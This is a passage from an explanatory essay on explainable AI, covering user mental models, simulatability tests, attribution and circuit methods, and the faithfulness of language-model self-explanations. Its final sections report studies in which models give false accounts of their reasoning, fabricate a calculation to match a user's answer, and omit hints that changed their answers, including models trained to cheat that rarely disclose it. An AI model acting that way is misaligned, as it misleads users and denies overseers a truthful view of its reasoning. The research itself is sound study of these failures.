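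The researchers then tested the idea without the network. They calculated seven simple statistics about fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome. They selected 11 of these 2,478 measurements and combined them in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. They tested this small model on 25 people from a different study. Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, picked at random, the model gives the person with the disease a higher score about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Similar models based on methylation or on the fragments' cell types did so 55% and 54% of the time.

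Anyone who knows what a DNA fragment is can understand this finding, and a laboratory can use it without Pleiades. That is a clearer transfer of knowledge than anything in the chess study, which conveyed the concept only through examples. It was possible because "fragment length" was already in H, and only its connection to Alzheimer's was missing.

But the connection may not be about the disease. The test included only 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 56% to 95%, and overlaps widely with the intervals for the other two models. Goodfire also points out that fragment length could reflect how the data were collected. For example, the fragments might have changed if one group's blood had waited longer before processing. Testing on a second study makes this less likely, since its clinic may have handled samples differently, but doesn't exclude it. So far Goodfire has found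 a promising candidate, which larger groups of patients and laboratory experiments could confirm or rule out, although it says in its later post that it discovered a previously unknown class of biomarkers.

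## How a person's picture of a model is formed and tested

Most people who use a model form their own picture of it, often within minutes, without ever getting a simple substitute for the model such as the fragment-length test that came out of Pleiades. Researchers judge that picture mainly by asking people to predict what the model will do.

### Where the picture comes from

People begin forming a mental model of an AI system before they use it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, lists people's expertise and earlier exposure to AI, such as through the media, among the things that influence how they see the system.

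Once people start using a system, they watch what it does and guess the rest by assuming it works as they do. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked people to predict whether an image classifier would label photographs as being about baseball. One participant reasoned that a football is much larger than any ball in a baseball picture. A person might tell the games apart that way, but the classifier may not compare ball sizes. Examples can correct such guesses. Another participant first expected bats and gloves to matter, but decided after feedback on many photographs that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more.

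People also use what they know about one AI system to understand another. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, give the example of predicting the risk of heart disease and of diabetes. Body mass index affects both risks equally, but chest pain matters more for heart disease. Someone who has learned how a program weighs these facts for heart disease may wrongly apply the same weights to diabetes. In their user studies, participants understood the second of two related systems best when the researchers explained how it differed from the first.

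Designers have the most control over explanations. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes the usual assumption that explanations let users build accurate mental models of what the system can do. One reason to doubt this is that beliefs support one another. Mueller and colleagues describe "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified belief. For instance, a person who believes that a translation program understands humour can blame the original joke whenever the program translates one badly.

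### Prediction as a test

Researchers can't see a person's mental model, and asking people whether they understand a system doesn't work well. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski surveyed 43 people who had tried prototype machine learning tools (*The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, 2020). People's ratings of how well they could make sense of a result were only weakly related to their ratings of how well they could explain where it came from, so someone who honestly says they understand a system could mean only one of these.

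Researchers infer a person's mental model from how well the person can predict the model's output, an ability called simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020) measured it in two ways in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, people study examples of a model's behaviour and then predict its output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with the model's output, and predict the output for a changed version of that input. For example, they might see that a model refused a loan to an applicant who earns $30,000, and predict whether it would still refuse her if she earned $40,000.

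To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers compare accuracy with and without it:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

A gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy is more impressive when people start at 85% than at 60%, because they have less room to improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the gain from explanations by the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the accuracy without explanations. A rise from 60% to 70% then scores 0.10/0.40, or 25%, and a rise from 85% to 95% scores 0.10/0.15, or 67%.

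The explanation must not give away the answer. Some explanations include the model's output, so a person who sees one for a test item can copy the answer from it. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another.

### Why the test must include the model's errors

Suppose a model sorts 100 photographs into dogs and wolves and gets 20 of them wrong. Ana can tell dogs from wolves perfectly and always predicts that the model will give the right answer. Her predictions are correct for 80 of the photographs, even though she knows nothing about the model.

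Ben has noticed that the model often labels dogs as wolves when there is snow in the picture. The set contains 24 photographs of dogs in snow, and the model gets half of them wrong. Ben predicts "wolf" for all 24 and the right answer for everything else. He foresees 12 of the model's 20 errors, but he also expects 12 that don't happen. His predictions are correct for 68 of the other photographs and 12 of the dogs in snow, so he scores 80 as well.

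The test doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben because people can do well on four fifths of it by knowing about dogs and wolves. Now suppose it contains the 20 errors and only 20 typical photographs that the model got right.

| | 80 correct outputs, 20 errors | 20 correct outputs, 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 + 0 = 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 + 0 = 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Ben | 68 + 12 = 80 of 100 (80%) | 17 + 12 = 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

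If an explanation had led Ana to predict the model as Ben does, the first test would show no gain and the second a gain of 22.5 points. The problem gets worse as models improve. With a model that is right 99% of the time, Ana would score 99%, and learning more about the model could hardly raise that score.

The example also shows that an accuracy figure means little until we know what a simple strategy would have scored on the same items.

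### Heat maps, word lists and similar pictures

A saliency map colours the parts of a picture according to how much they counted for or against a network's answer. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether such maps help people predict an image classifier's output. Their 64 participants with technical backgrounds predicted whether the network would detect a cat, or in half the cases a horse, in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones along with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12.

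People with the maps were right 60.7% of the time, and people without them 55.1%. If the maps made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 4.5% of the time. Both groups would have done better by answering "it will detect one" every time, which was the right answer for ten of the 14 photographs, or 71%. The network had correctly detected the animal in six photographs, detected one that wasn't there in four, and missed the animal in the other four. Participants instead tried to work out when the network would be correct, and they expected it to be correct in 67.3% of cases, when it was correct in only 42.9%.

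Going by the published averages, the maps made almost no difference on photographs the network got right, where both groups scored about 79%. Most of the improvement was on animals the network missed, where accuracy rose from about 30% to 44%. The researchers caution that they didn't design the study to compare these cases. If the pattern is real, the maps mostly helped where participants' picture of the network was least accurate, but accuracy there was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

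The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed what the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features named by the group with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or outlines, compared with 55% in the group without maps. But a person who knows that legs matter still doesn't know how much they matter, or whether the network will detect them when a horse is standing in tall grass. The maps also can't highlight a property of the whole picture, such as poor contrast.

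Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers made correct and incorrect outputs equally common, so Ana's strategy would have scored 50%. Two results stood out. LIME, which lists the words or facts that count most for an output and weights each one, raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests.

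These results are modest. The margins of error were about nine points either way, and the two gains were the only ones among 20 overlapping comparisons to pass the usual 5% threshold, when chance alone would produce about one. Participants also did the same prediction task before and after seeing explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. To avoid this problem, *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) recommends having a randomly chosen group do the same task without the explanation.

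One of the failures shows how an accurate explanation can be useless for prediction. The network had judged a review positive, and the explanation was a rule that reviews containing the word "bittersweet" are very likely to be judged positive. The changed review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied and gave people no reason to expect either answer. After seeing explanations of various kinds for this item, only 7 of 13 people predicted the output correctly.

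Glasgow and colleagues recruited 149 people online for their baseball study and included a comparison group. Everyone predicted the classifier's output for three blocks of 20 photographs and learned the result after each one. In the last two blocks, one group also saw each photograph's four "nearest neighbours", the photographs that the network represented most similarly. In the final block, this group averaged 14.3 correct predictions and the other group 12.8.

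That is a clear benefit, but the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in every block, so someone who knew nothing about it could have scored 14 by always expecting the right answer. The group without neighbours scored lower than this because they predicted errors in the wrong places. The group with neighbours scored only slightly above 14. As with Ben, such an average may hide some real knowledge of when the classifier fails.

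People who saw the neighbours also became worse at judging for themselves whether a photograph was about baseball, with their accuracy falling from about 99% to about 93%. Some of them seem to have adopted the classifier's mistakes while learning how it grouped pictures.

### When a language model explains itself

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to use than a heat map. In January 2026, Hong and Roth tested such explanations with 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly, and the follow-up whether some do. In the second phase, participants also saw the model's explanation of its first answer.

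Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. If the two phases were separate samples, the margin of error would be about five points either way. Both phases used the same questions, so an analysis that accounts for this might narrow the margin, but the main text reports no significance test for the gain. The abstract says explanations "consistently improve" people's accuracy, which is a stronger claim than these numbers justify.

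The participants' comments help to explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one participant read that a national programme offers free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to work out how the model would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After reading a comparison of postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant assumed that the model would describe police work as dangerous.

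Hong and Roth also gave the task to AI models acting as judges, a common and cheap substitute for human participants. Accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one. Some of this gain may be due to scoring, since the judges could apparently decline to guess. But a researcher who had tested only the AI judges would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful, even though people gained only two points. On the items that people also judged, the AI's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

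### AI stand-ins for people

Much of the recent evidence that explanations help comes from AI judges rather than people. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two facts. Five other AI models served as judges and predicted the tested models' answers. When given the tested models' explanations, the judges made 11% to 37% fewer errors, which raised their accuracy by roughly 4 to 11 percentage points.

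Little of this benefit depended on which model wrote the explanation. When Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern in questions about short passages of text. Reasoning written by Llama 3 raised a judge's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama 3's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting those of two other models. So about three quarters of the gain could have come from information about the passage that would help predict any competent reader's answers. The remaining quarter is better evidence that an explanation contains something particular to the model, but it doesn't establish that the explanation accurately describes how the model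 reached its answer.

In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues) showed that AI judges can predict a model's outputs without an explanation of the model. The judges were language models, asked to predict the outputs of text classifiers on tests where half of those outputs were errors. On several datasets they scored above 70% when given only the task description and the category names. A judge that always chose the correct category would score 50%, so these judges must have predicted at least 40% of the errors. Presumably the same texts misled both the judges and the classifiers.

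The content of the explanation often made little difference. For a classifier that identified people's occupations, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "scholarship" and "professor". The judges scored 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped most on a harder task, sorting comments by emotions as similar as anger and annoyance, where the judges' own answers were less reliable.

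Hiding the category names only partly solves the problem. If "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", the judge can't answer directly, but an explanation can still reveal what Class 0 means. Poché and colleagues wrote a deliberately empty explanation that gave only the original category name, and it beat every real explanation method they tested. They recommend including such a baseline and using more of the model's errors as test items.

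People can also predict from their knowledge of the world instead of the explanation, and *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that this is hard to prevent. But people may not do this to the same extent as AI judges, so these results don't show that explanations fail, though they are a reason to run more studies with people.

### Feeling that one understands

In the January study, people's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy barely changed. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a similar gap in 2002, the "illusion of explanatory depth". *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises their work as showing that people believe they know how a bicycle or a zip works, but their confidence collapses when someone asks them to explain it in detail.

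*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites evidence that even a scientifically accurate video can lead learners to overestimate what they have understood, and that explaining the material themselves helps them find gaps in their understanding. A clear explanation is easy to follow, and people can mistake this ease for the ability to produce the explanation themselves or apply it to a new case.

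*Irresponsible Counselors* also describes work by Michael Chromik and colleagues that extends the finding to AI. After reading explanations of a model, users felt they understood it but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. The January study had a similar result, but it measured confidence in particular predictions, whereas Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood a mechanism.

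People's opinions of explanations are also a poor guide to whether the explanations help them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher predicted the model's outputs better with it. For film reviews, the estimated change in accuracy when the rating rose from 4 to 5 ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 5.2, so a useful relationship remains possible. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that adding explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance.

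Explanations don't always raise people's confidence. Saliency maps barely changed confidence in the 2020 study, and people who saw nearest neighbours in the baseball study were slightly less confident than the others, although they predicted better. A row of mismatched pictures may show people that a classifier is strange, whereas a fluent paragraph makes a model look as if it reasons the way the reader does. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different tasks and scales.

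### Guessing what a language model can do

Someone choosing what to use a chatbot for has to predict whether it will get a question right, which is simpler than predicting its exact output. People usually make this prediction after seeing the chatbot answer a few other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalisation function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

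For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change what people expected for the other. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom had no effect on how well they expected the model to do arithmetic. The changes that did occur followed regular patterns, and BERT, a small language model, learned to predict which pairs would produce them. According to BERT's predictions, people are more likely to revise their beliefs after an error (46%) than after a success (32%). They also infer little about a hard question from success on an easy one, but think much less of the model after it fails an easy one.

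These would be sensible rules for judging a person. Someone who can do university economics can almost certainly add and subtract. But Llama 2, a language model from 2023, correctly worked out how much of an extra $100 of income people would spend and got a short arithmetic problem wrong. It also solved a football puzzle about players swapping positions but failed another that was almost identical. Seeing the correct answers had made people more confident that it would get the other questions right.

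A better model can produce worse results in use if people overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user sees that the first model is limited and gives it only arithmetic, but sees the second solve a hard calculus problem and gives it all three kinds of question. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the first model makes no mistakes and the second gets all 100 single-variable calculus questions wrong.

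They then looked for this effect in eight real models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for a user who accepts a 50% chance of error, but worst for one who needs to be 99% sure. It came last by a small margin, scoring 0.379 while the others scored between 0.381 and 0.392. At this strict setting, the score mostly reflects how much people doubted that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. The comparison also used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. The evidence that people overestimated all eight models on questions the models got wrong is much stronger than the evidence that they overestimated GPT-4 the most.

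Newer models are far better than these, and people have had time to get used to them. People also made these judgements after seeing a single answer, while regular users see thousands. Whether people still overgeneralise in this way depends on whether the remaining errors fall where a person would expect them, and we can't learn that from the 2024 data.

### Whether prediction is enough

Hase and Bansal value simulatability because they think that being able to predict a model's outputs indicates an understanding of why it produces them. This is reasonable if the test is varied enough to rule out other ways of succeeding. A test that includes the model's errors rules out Ana, who knows only the right answers, but not someone who makes the same mistakes as the model. For example, a person who can't tell a husky from a wolf may predict the dog-and-wolf model's errors very well just by saying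 what they see. The AI judges that scored above 70% without any explanation probably succeeded in a similar way.

Two people can also make the same predictions from different mental models, as with the two designs for the staircase network. To tell the mental models apart, a researcher can choose test items on which their predictions differ. For example, one person might think a network recognises horses by their legs, and another that it uses the fences that often appear behind them. They would make the same predictions for ordinary photographs of horses in paddocks, but different ones for a photograph of a fence with no horse. Counterfactual tests are useful for this reason, provided the researcher has thought of the right alternatives.

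Someone who predicts a model's output poorly may still understand the model. Alqaraawi and colleagues mention an experiment in which 1,250 people estimated the output of a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. They did better when they could see the weights and the model had two inputs instead of eight. Someone can understand such a model completely and still get the sum wrong. Language models are also hard to predict because they may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated that even a predictor who knew the most likely answer to every question could have removed only 77.8% of the errors in predicting one of their models.

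As with the stair lamp, how much a person needs to understand beyond what the model will do depends on their goal. A journalist deciding which passages to check only needs to predict accurately where her transcription program will fail, but an engineer who wants to fix the program has to know why it fails.

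## When an explanation does not match the model

An engineer who wants to fix a transcription program needs an explanation that is true of that program. Researchers call this faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the model's output. An explanation can be clear, and can even help people predict what the model will do, without being faithful.

### Scores that add up

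Attribution methods give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. Many of them follow a rule called completeness, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define as

sum of the scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Here f is the model, x is the input, and the baseline is whatever the method compares the input with, such as an all-black picture or the training data. If a loan model gives one applicant 0.7 and applicants on average 0.4, the scores for her income, debts and so on have to add up to 0.3. The rule is appealing because the scores account for the whole difference. Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, satisfy it.

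People often take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. A model with a single input is enough to show that this doesn't follow. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 6x − 5x²

With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The score is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 for f and (6 − 5) − 0 = 1 for g. But if the input rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 while g falls to 0.55. g peaks at x = 0.6, so it is already falling at 1, where its slope is 6 − 10 = −4.

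Suppose x is an applicant's savings and the output is her credit rating. If the bank uses g and she saves a little more because savings had a positive score, her rating will drop. The score is correct as a comparison with the baseline, since having savings of 1 rather than 0 raised the output by 1, but she wanted to know whether saving a little more would raise her rating.

A score of zero can be misleading too, because the feature may still affect the output. The model x − x² gets a score of 0 for the same input and baseline, but its output falls from 0 to −0.11 when x rises to 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took scores close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

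### When scores are no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about.
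- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it.

Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Now suppose someone wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, and decides using only the scores. Whatever rule they use,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In this example, specificity is the chance of a right answer that the rule guarantees for every rising model, and sensitivity is the chance it guarantees for every falling model. A rule that guarantees 70% for rising models can guarantee at most 30% for falling ones, and a person could match that by ignoring the scores and answering "rising" at random 70% of the time.

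The proof works like the example with f and g. We can make the model behave however we like near the input. The score also depends on the baseline, part of which lies away from the input, so we can change the model there until the score is any number we choose. A model that rises near the input can therefore have the same score as one that falls there, and nobody can tell them apart from the score alone.

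This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the networks people actually train often behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages over a simple family of models, and there the answer depends heavily on the baseline. Take models of the form ax² − x, where a comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the input be 1. If half of the baseline is at 0.8 and half at −0.8, the score has the wrong sign for about 31% of the models. If all of it is at 0.8, the figure is about 2%. (The proposition in the paper's main text puts it above 25% for both baselines, which can't be right for the second one.)

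Their experiments are better evidence about what happens in practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three image collections, then compared the scores with what happened when they changed a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its slope, did much better on some of the tables. No method did much better than guessing on images, but the researchers treated single pixels as features, while people usually read a heat map by region.

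They recommend changing a feature and running the model again to see what happens. Suppose the output of a one-feature model can't change faster than its input. By their formula, five random runs give a 92% chance of detecting that the output moves by 0.01 somewhere within a range of 0.05. With ten features varying together, it takes about 20,000 runs. A computer can often do that quickly, but someone who was refused a loan usually can't run the bank's model.

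### Maps that survived random weights

A more basic problem is that some methods' saliency maps barely change when a network loses what it has learned. Julius Adebayo, Been Kim and colleagues showed this in 2018 by replacing the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, starting from the last layer and working backwards, and redrawing the maps as they went.

Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture. A photograph of a bird contains the bird's outline whatever the network has learned, so a map that highlights the outline doesn't show that the network used it. The maps from some other methods, including plain slopes, did change, so the test is a reason to reject particular methods rather than all saliency maps. Passing the test doesn't prove that a map is faithful, because a map can depend on the weights and still be misleading about what they do. Researchers later found a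 similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which produced plausible features from language models with random parameters.

### Many explanations of one network

An explanation that describes individual neurons doesn't reduce a network to a few scores, but other explanations may also fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics that here means only one explanation passes the tests researchers use. They trained a network on the staircase task, "exclusive or", with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for an exhaustive search.

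They first found 85 circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that still give the right answers when the rest are removed. For each circuit, they tried to label every neuron with a logical operation, such as "at least one input is on", so that the labels fitted the activations and led to the right output. There were on average about 536 ways to do this per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

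The original staircase network shows how one neuron can get two labels. Its first hidden neuron has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs. The neuron detects that at least one input is on if we count anything above 0 as "yes", or that both are on if we count only 2. Only the first label works, because the second neuron already detects "both", and two detectors for "both" can't distinguish one input being on from none.

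But suppose training had produced two copies of the first neuron, each with half the output weight. We could label one copy "at least one" and the other "both", or the reverse, or label both "at least one". All three explanations fit every activation and lead to the right output, even though the first two give different labels to neurons that do the same thing.

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from a procedure and looking for parts of the network that behave like its steps. Exclusive or can be computed by many procedures, such as "at least one but not both" and "left only or right only". They tried two procedures and found 159 ways to match them to parts of the network, with at least one for each procedure. All 159 passed a test in which the researchers altered activations and checked that the output changed as expected from the procedure.

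As the network's hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

Some of this mismatch comes from the labels rather than the network. For the duplicated neuron, "each copy counts the inputs that are on" is a better description than any of the three above, which reduce a count to a yes or a no. But allowing richer descriptions creates another problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any procedure if the translation between activations and steps can be arbitrarily complex, because the translation can in effect do the computing itself. Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only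 linear translations, but their results then depend on the assumption that networks encode information linearly.

### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and see whether they match. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy the next item from an earlier sequence, as in the induction-head example. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others.

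The models seem to copy rare and common words in the same way, even though the circuits for rare words were larger and had different connections. The connections that appeared only with rare words also helped with common ones. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough to recover at least 99% of their performance. The differences between the circuits seem to come from the extraction method, so comparing the diagrams could wrongly suggest that the models copy rare words in a special way.

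Mahale (2026) reached a more pessimistic result in *Explanation Multiplicity* with GPT-2 small, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale ran circuit extraction with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published tools. This produced 7,561 usable circuits, and Mahale turned each into a short statement about its size and location in the model. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers.

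Circuit size explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed only in location, compared with 38% for random circuits.

Mahale also found almost no agreement in what the circuits do, which seems to contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues. The studies used different models and tasks, but the more important difference is probably what they varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept one extraction method, while Mahale changed the method, including the measure of a good circuit. Some measures test whether a circuit can do the task alone, and others test how much worse the model performs without it. A model can need a circuit that can't do the task alone, and many of Mahale's circuits may have been of this kind, since a third of them had only ten connections.

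A single circuit diagram is weak evidence of how a model works until someone has repeated the extraction. The result can depend on the examples as well as the settings, so *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes methods with guarantees of stability.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models can also describe their own reasoning in words. Whether a description helps people predict the model is a separate question from whether it is true, and testing its truth requires independent evidence of what happened inside the model.

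Lindsey and colleagues had such evidence when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. Their attribution graph showed two parallel routes. One used rough sizes and led to a feature for sums near 92. The other used last digits and combined "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". Claude answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the graph did not show that procedure. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

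The mismatch is easy to explain without assuming that the model meant to deceive anyone. Claude learned to explain arithmetic from text in which people describe carrying the 1. It learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until its answers were right, and neither process required its explanation to match its method.

The last-digit feature was also active in unexpected places, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to produce the year 1995. The model seems to treat the journal's founding year as a number ending in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit route, but the evidence about its full method is weaker because attribution graphs leave some of the computation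 unexplained.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more worrying case from the same research. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote as if it had calculated it, although the researchers found no trace of a calculation. In one version, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model wrote different steps that led to the new one.

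### Hints that a model leaves out

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test one aspect of this reasoning's faithfulness without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In a 2025 study from Anthropic, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, read the models' reasoning in the 10,276 cases where a written hint had apparently changed the answer. Seed-1.6-Flash disclosed the hint least often, in 39.7% of its cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often,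 in 89.9%. Larger models did not clearly disclose hints more often than smaller ones.

Young scored the same cases a second way, by searching for telltale words and then sending the unclear cases to three other AI judges.

| Hint | Changed answers | Disclosed, single judge | Disclosed, word search and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
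| The answer appears in hidden labels | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, the two methods differ by 43 percentage points. The word search counted any mention of the professor. The single judge decided whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion, so a passing mention before an unrelated argument might not count. Both definitions of disclosure are reasonable, but a figure like "54% faithful" means little unless readers know which one was used. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in 2025, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

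The lowest figure in the table, 35% in the first row, is also the least certain, because models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. The sixth kind of hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers still switched to it. If about as many of the 650 switches in the first row had nothing to do with the hint, the true disclosure rate there would be closer to 50%.

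A person who reads only the final answer learns much less than one who also reads the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress mentions of the hint, though a short answer omits most of the reasoning anyway. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which examines this gap further, also cites evidence that some models settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning that no longer affects it.

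Incomplete reasoning can still help someone watching for misconduct, as long as it mentions cheating reasonably often. The figures of around 80% for the last two hints are encouraging. But Chen and colleagues found that when training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time, so models that have learned to cheat may be the least likely to disclose it.

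### Explanations as idealisations

One reply is that every useful explanation leaves something out. Physicists often ignore air resistance when they calculate how a ball falls, and few people would call this dishonest. Philosophers use the term "idealisations" for deliberate simplifications like this. An explanation of a model with trillions of parameters has to simplify even more.

Rival explanations aren't always a problem in science. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. People who want an explanation only to predict or control a model may not mind that thousands of others would work as well.

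This is a good defence of some explanations. At x = 1, the line with slope −4 is an idealisation of g. It predicts 0.6 at x = 1.1, where the true value is 0.55, but it is far off at x = 0, where it predicts 5 instead of 0. A person can use the line near x = 1 and check how far from there it stays accurate. The attribution score of 1, read as advice about saving more, gets the direction of the effect wrong, so it isn't a rough version of the same information.

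Claude's account of carrying the 1 also leads to the right total, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know when the model makes mistakes, because they would look for errors in sums that need a carry. If the model combines a rough size with a last digit, errors should be more likely when the rough size falls about halfway between two candidates, such as 90 when the choice is 85 or 95. That can happen with or without a carry. Reasoning that leaves out a hint omits what changed the answer. A physicist who ignores the air knows she is doing so and has some idea of when it matters, but the reader of an unfaithful explanation doesn't know what is missing.

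### Testing an explanation by intervention

Researchers can often find out what is missing by intervening, as they do in activation patching. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's Texas features with California features, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Changing the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem was also an intervention, but it required no access to the model's internals.

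A failed intervention is stronger evidence than a successful one. All 159 placements in the exclusive-or network passed their intervention tests perfectly, so passing didn't show which of them was right. When researchers remove a part, it may seem unimportant because another part takes over. Lindsey and colleagues often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get an interesting effect, which suggests that the graphs had captured only some of the model's computation.

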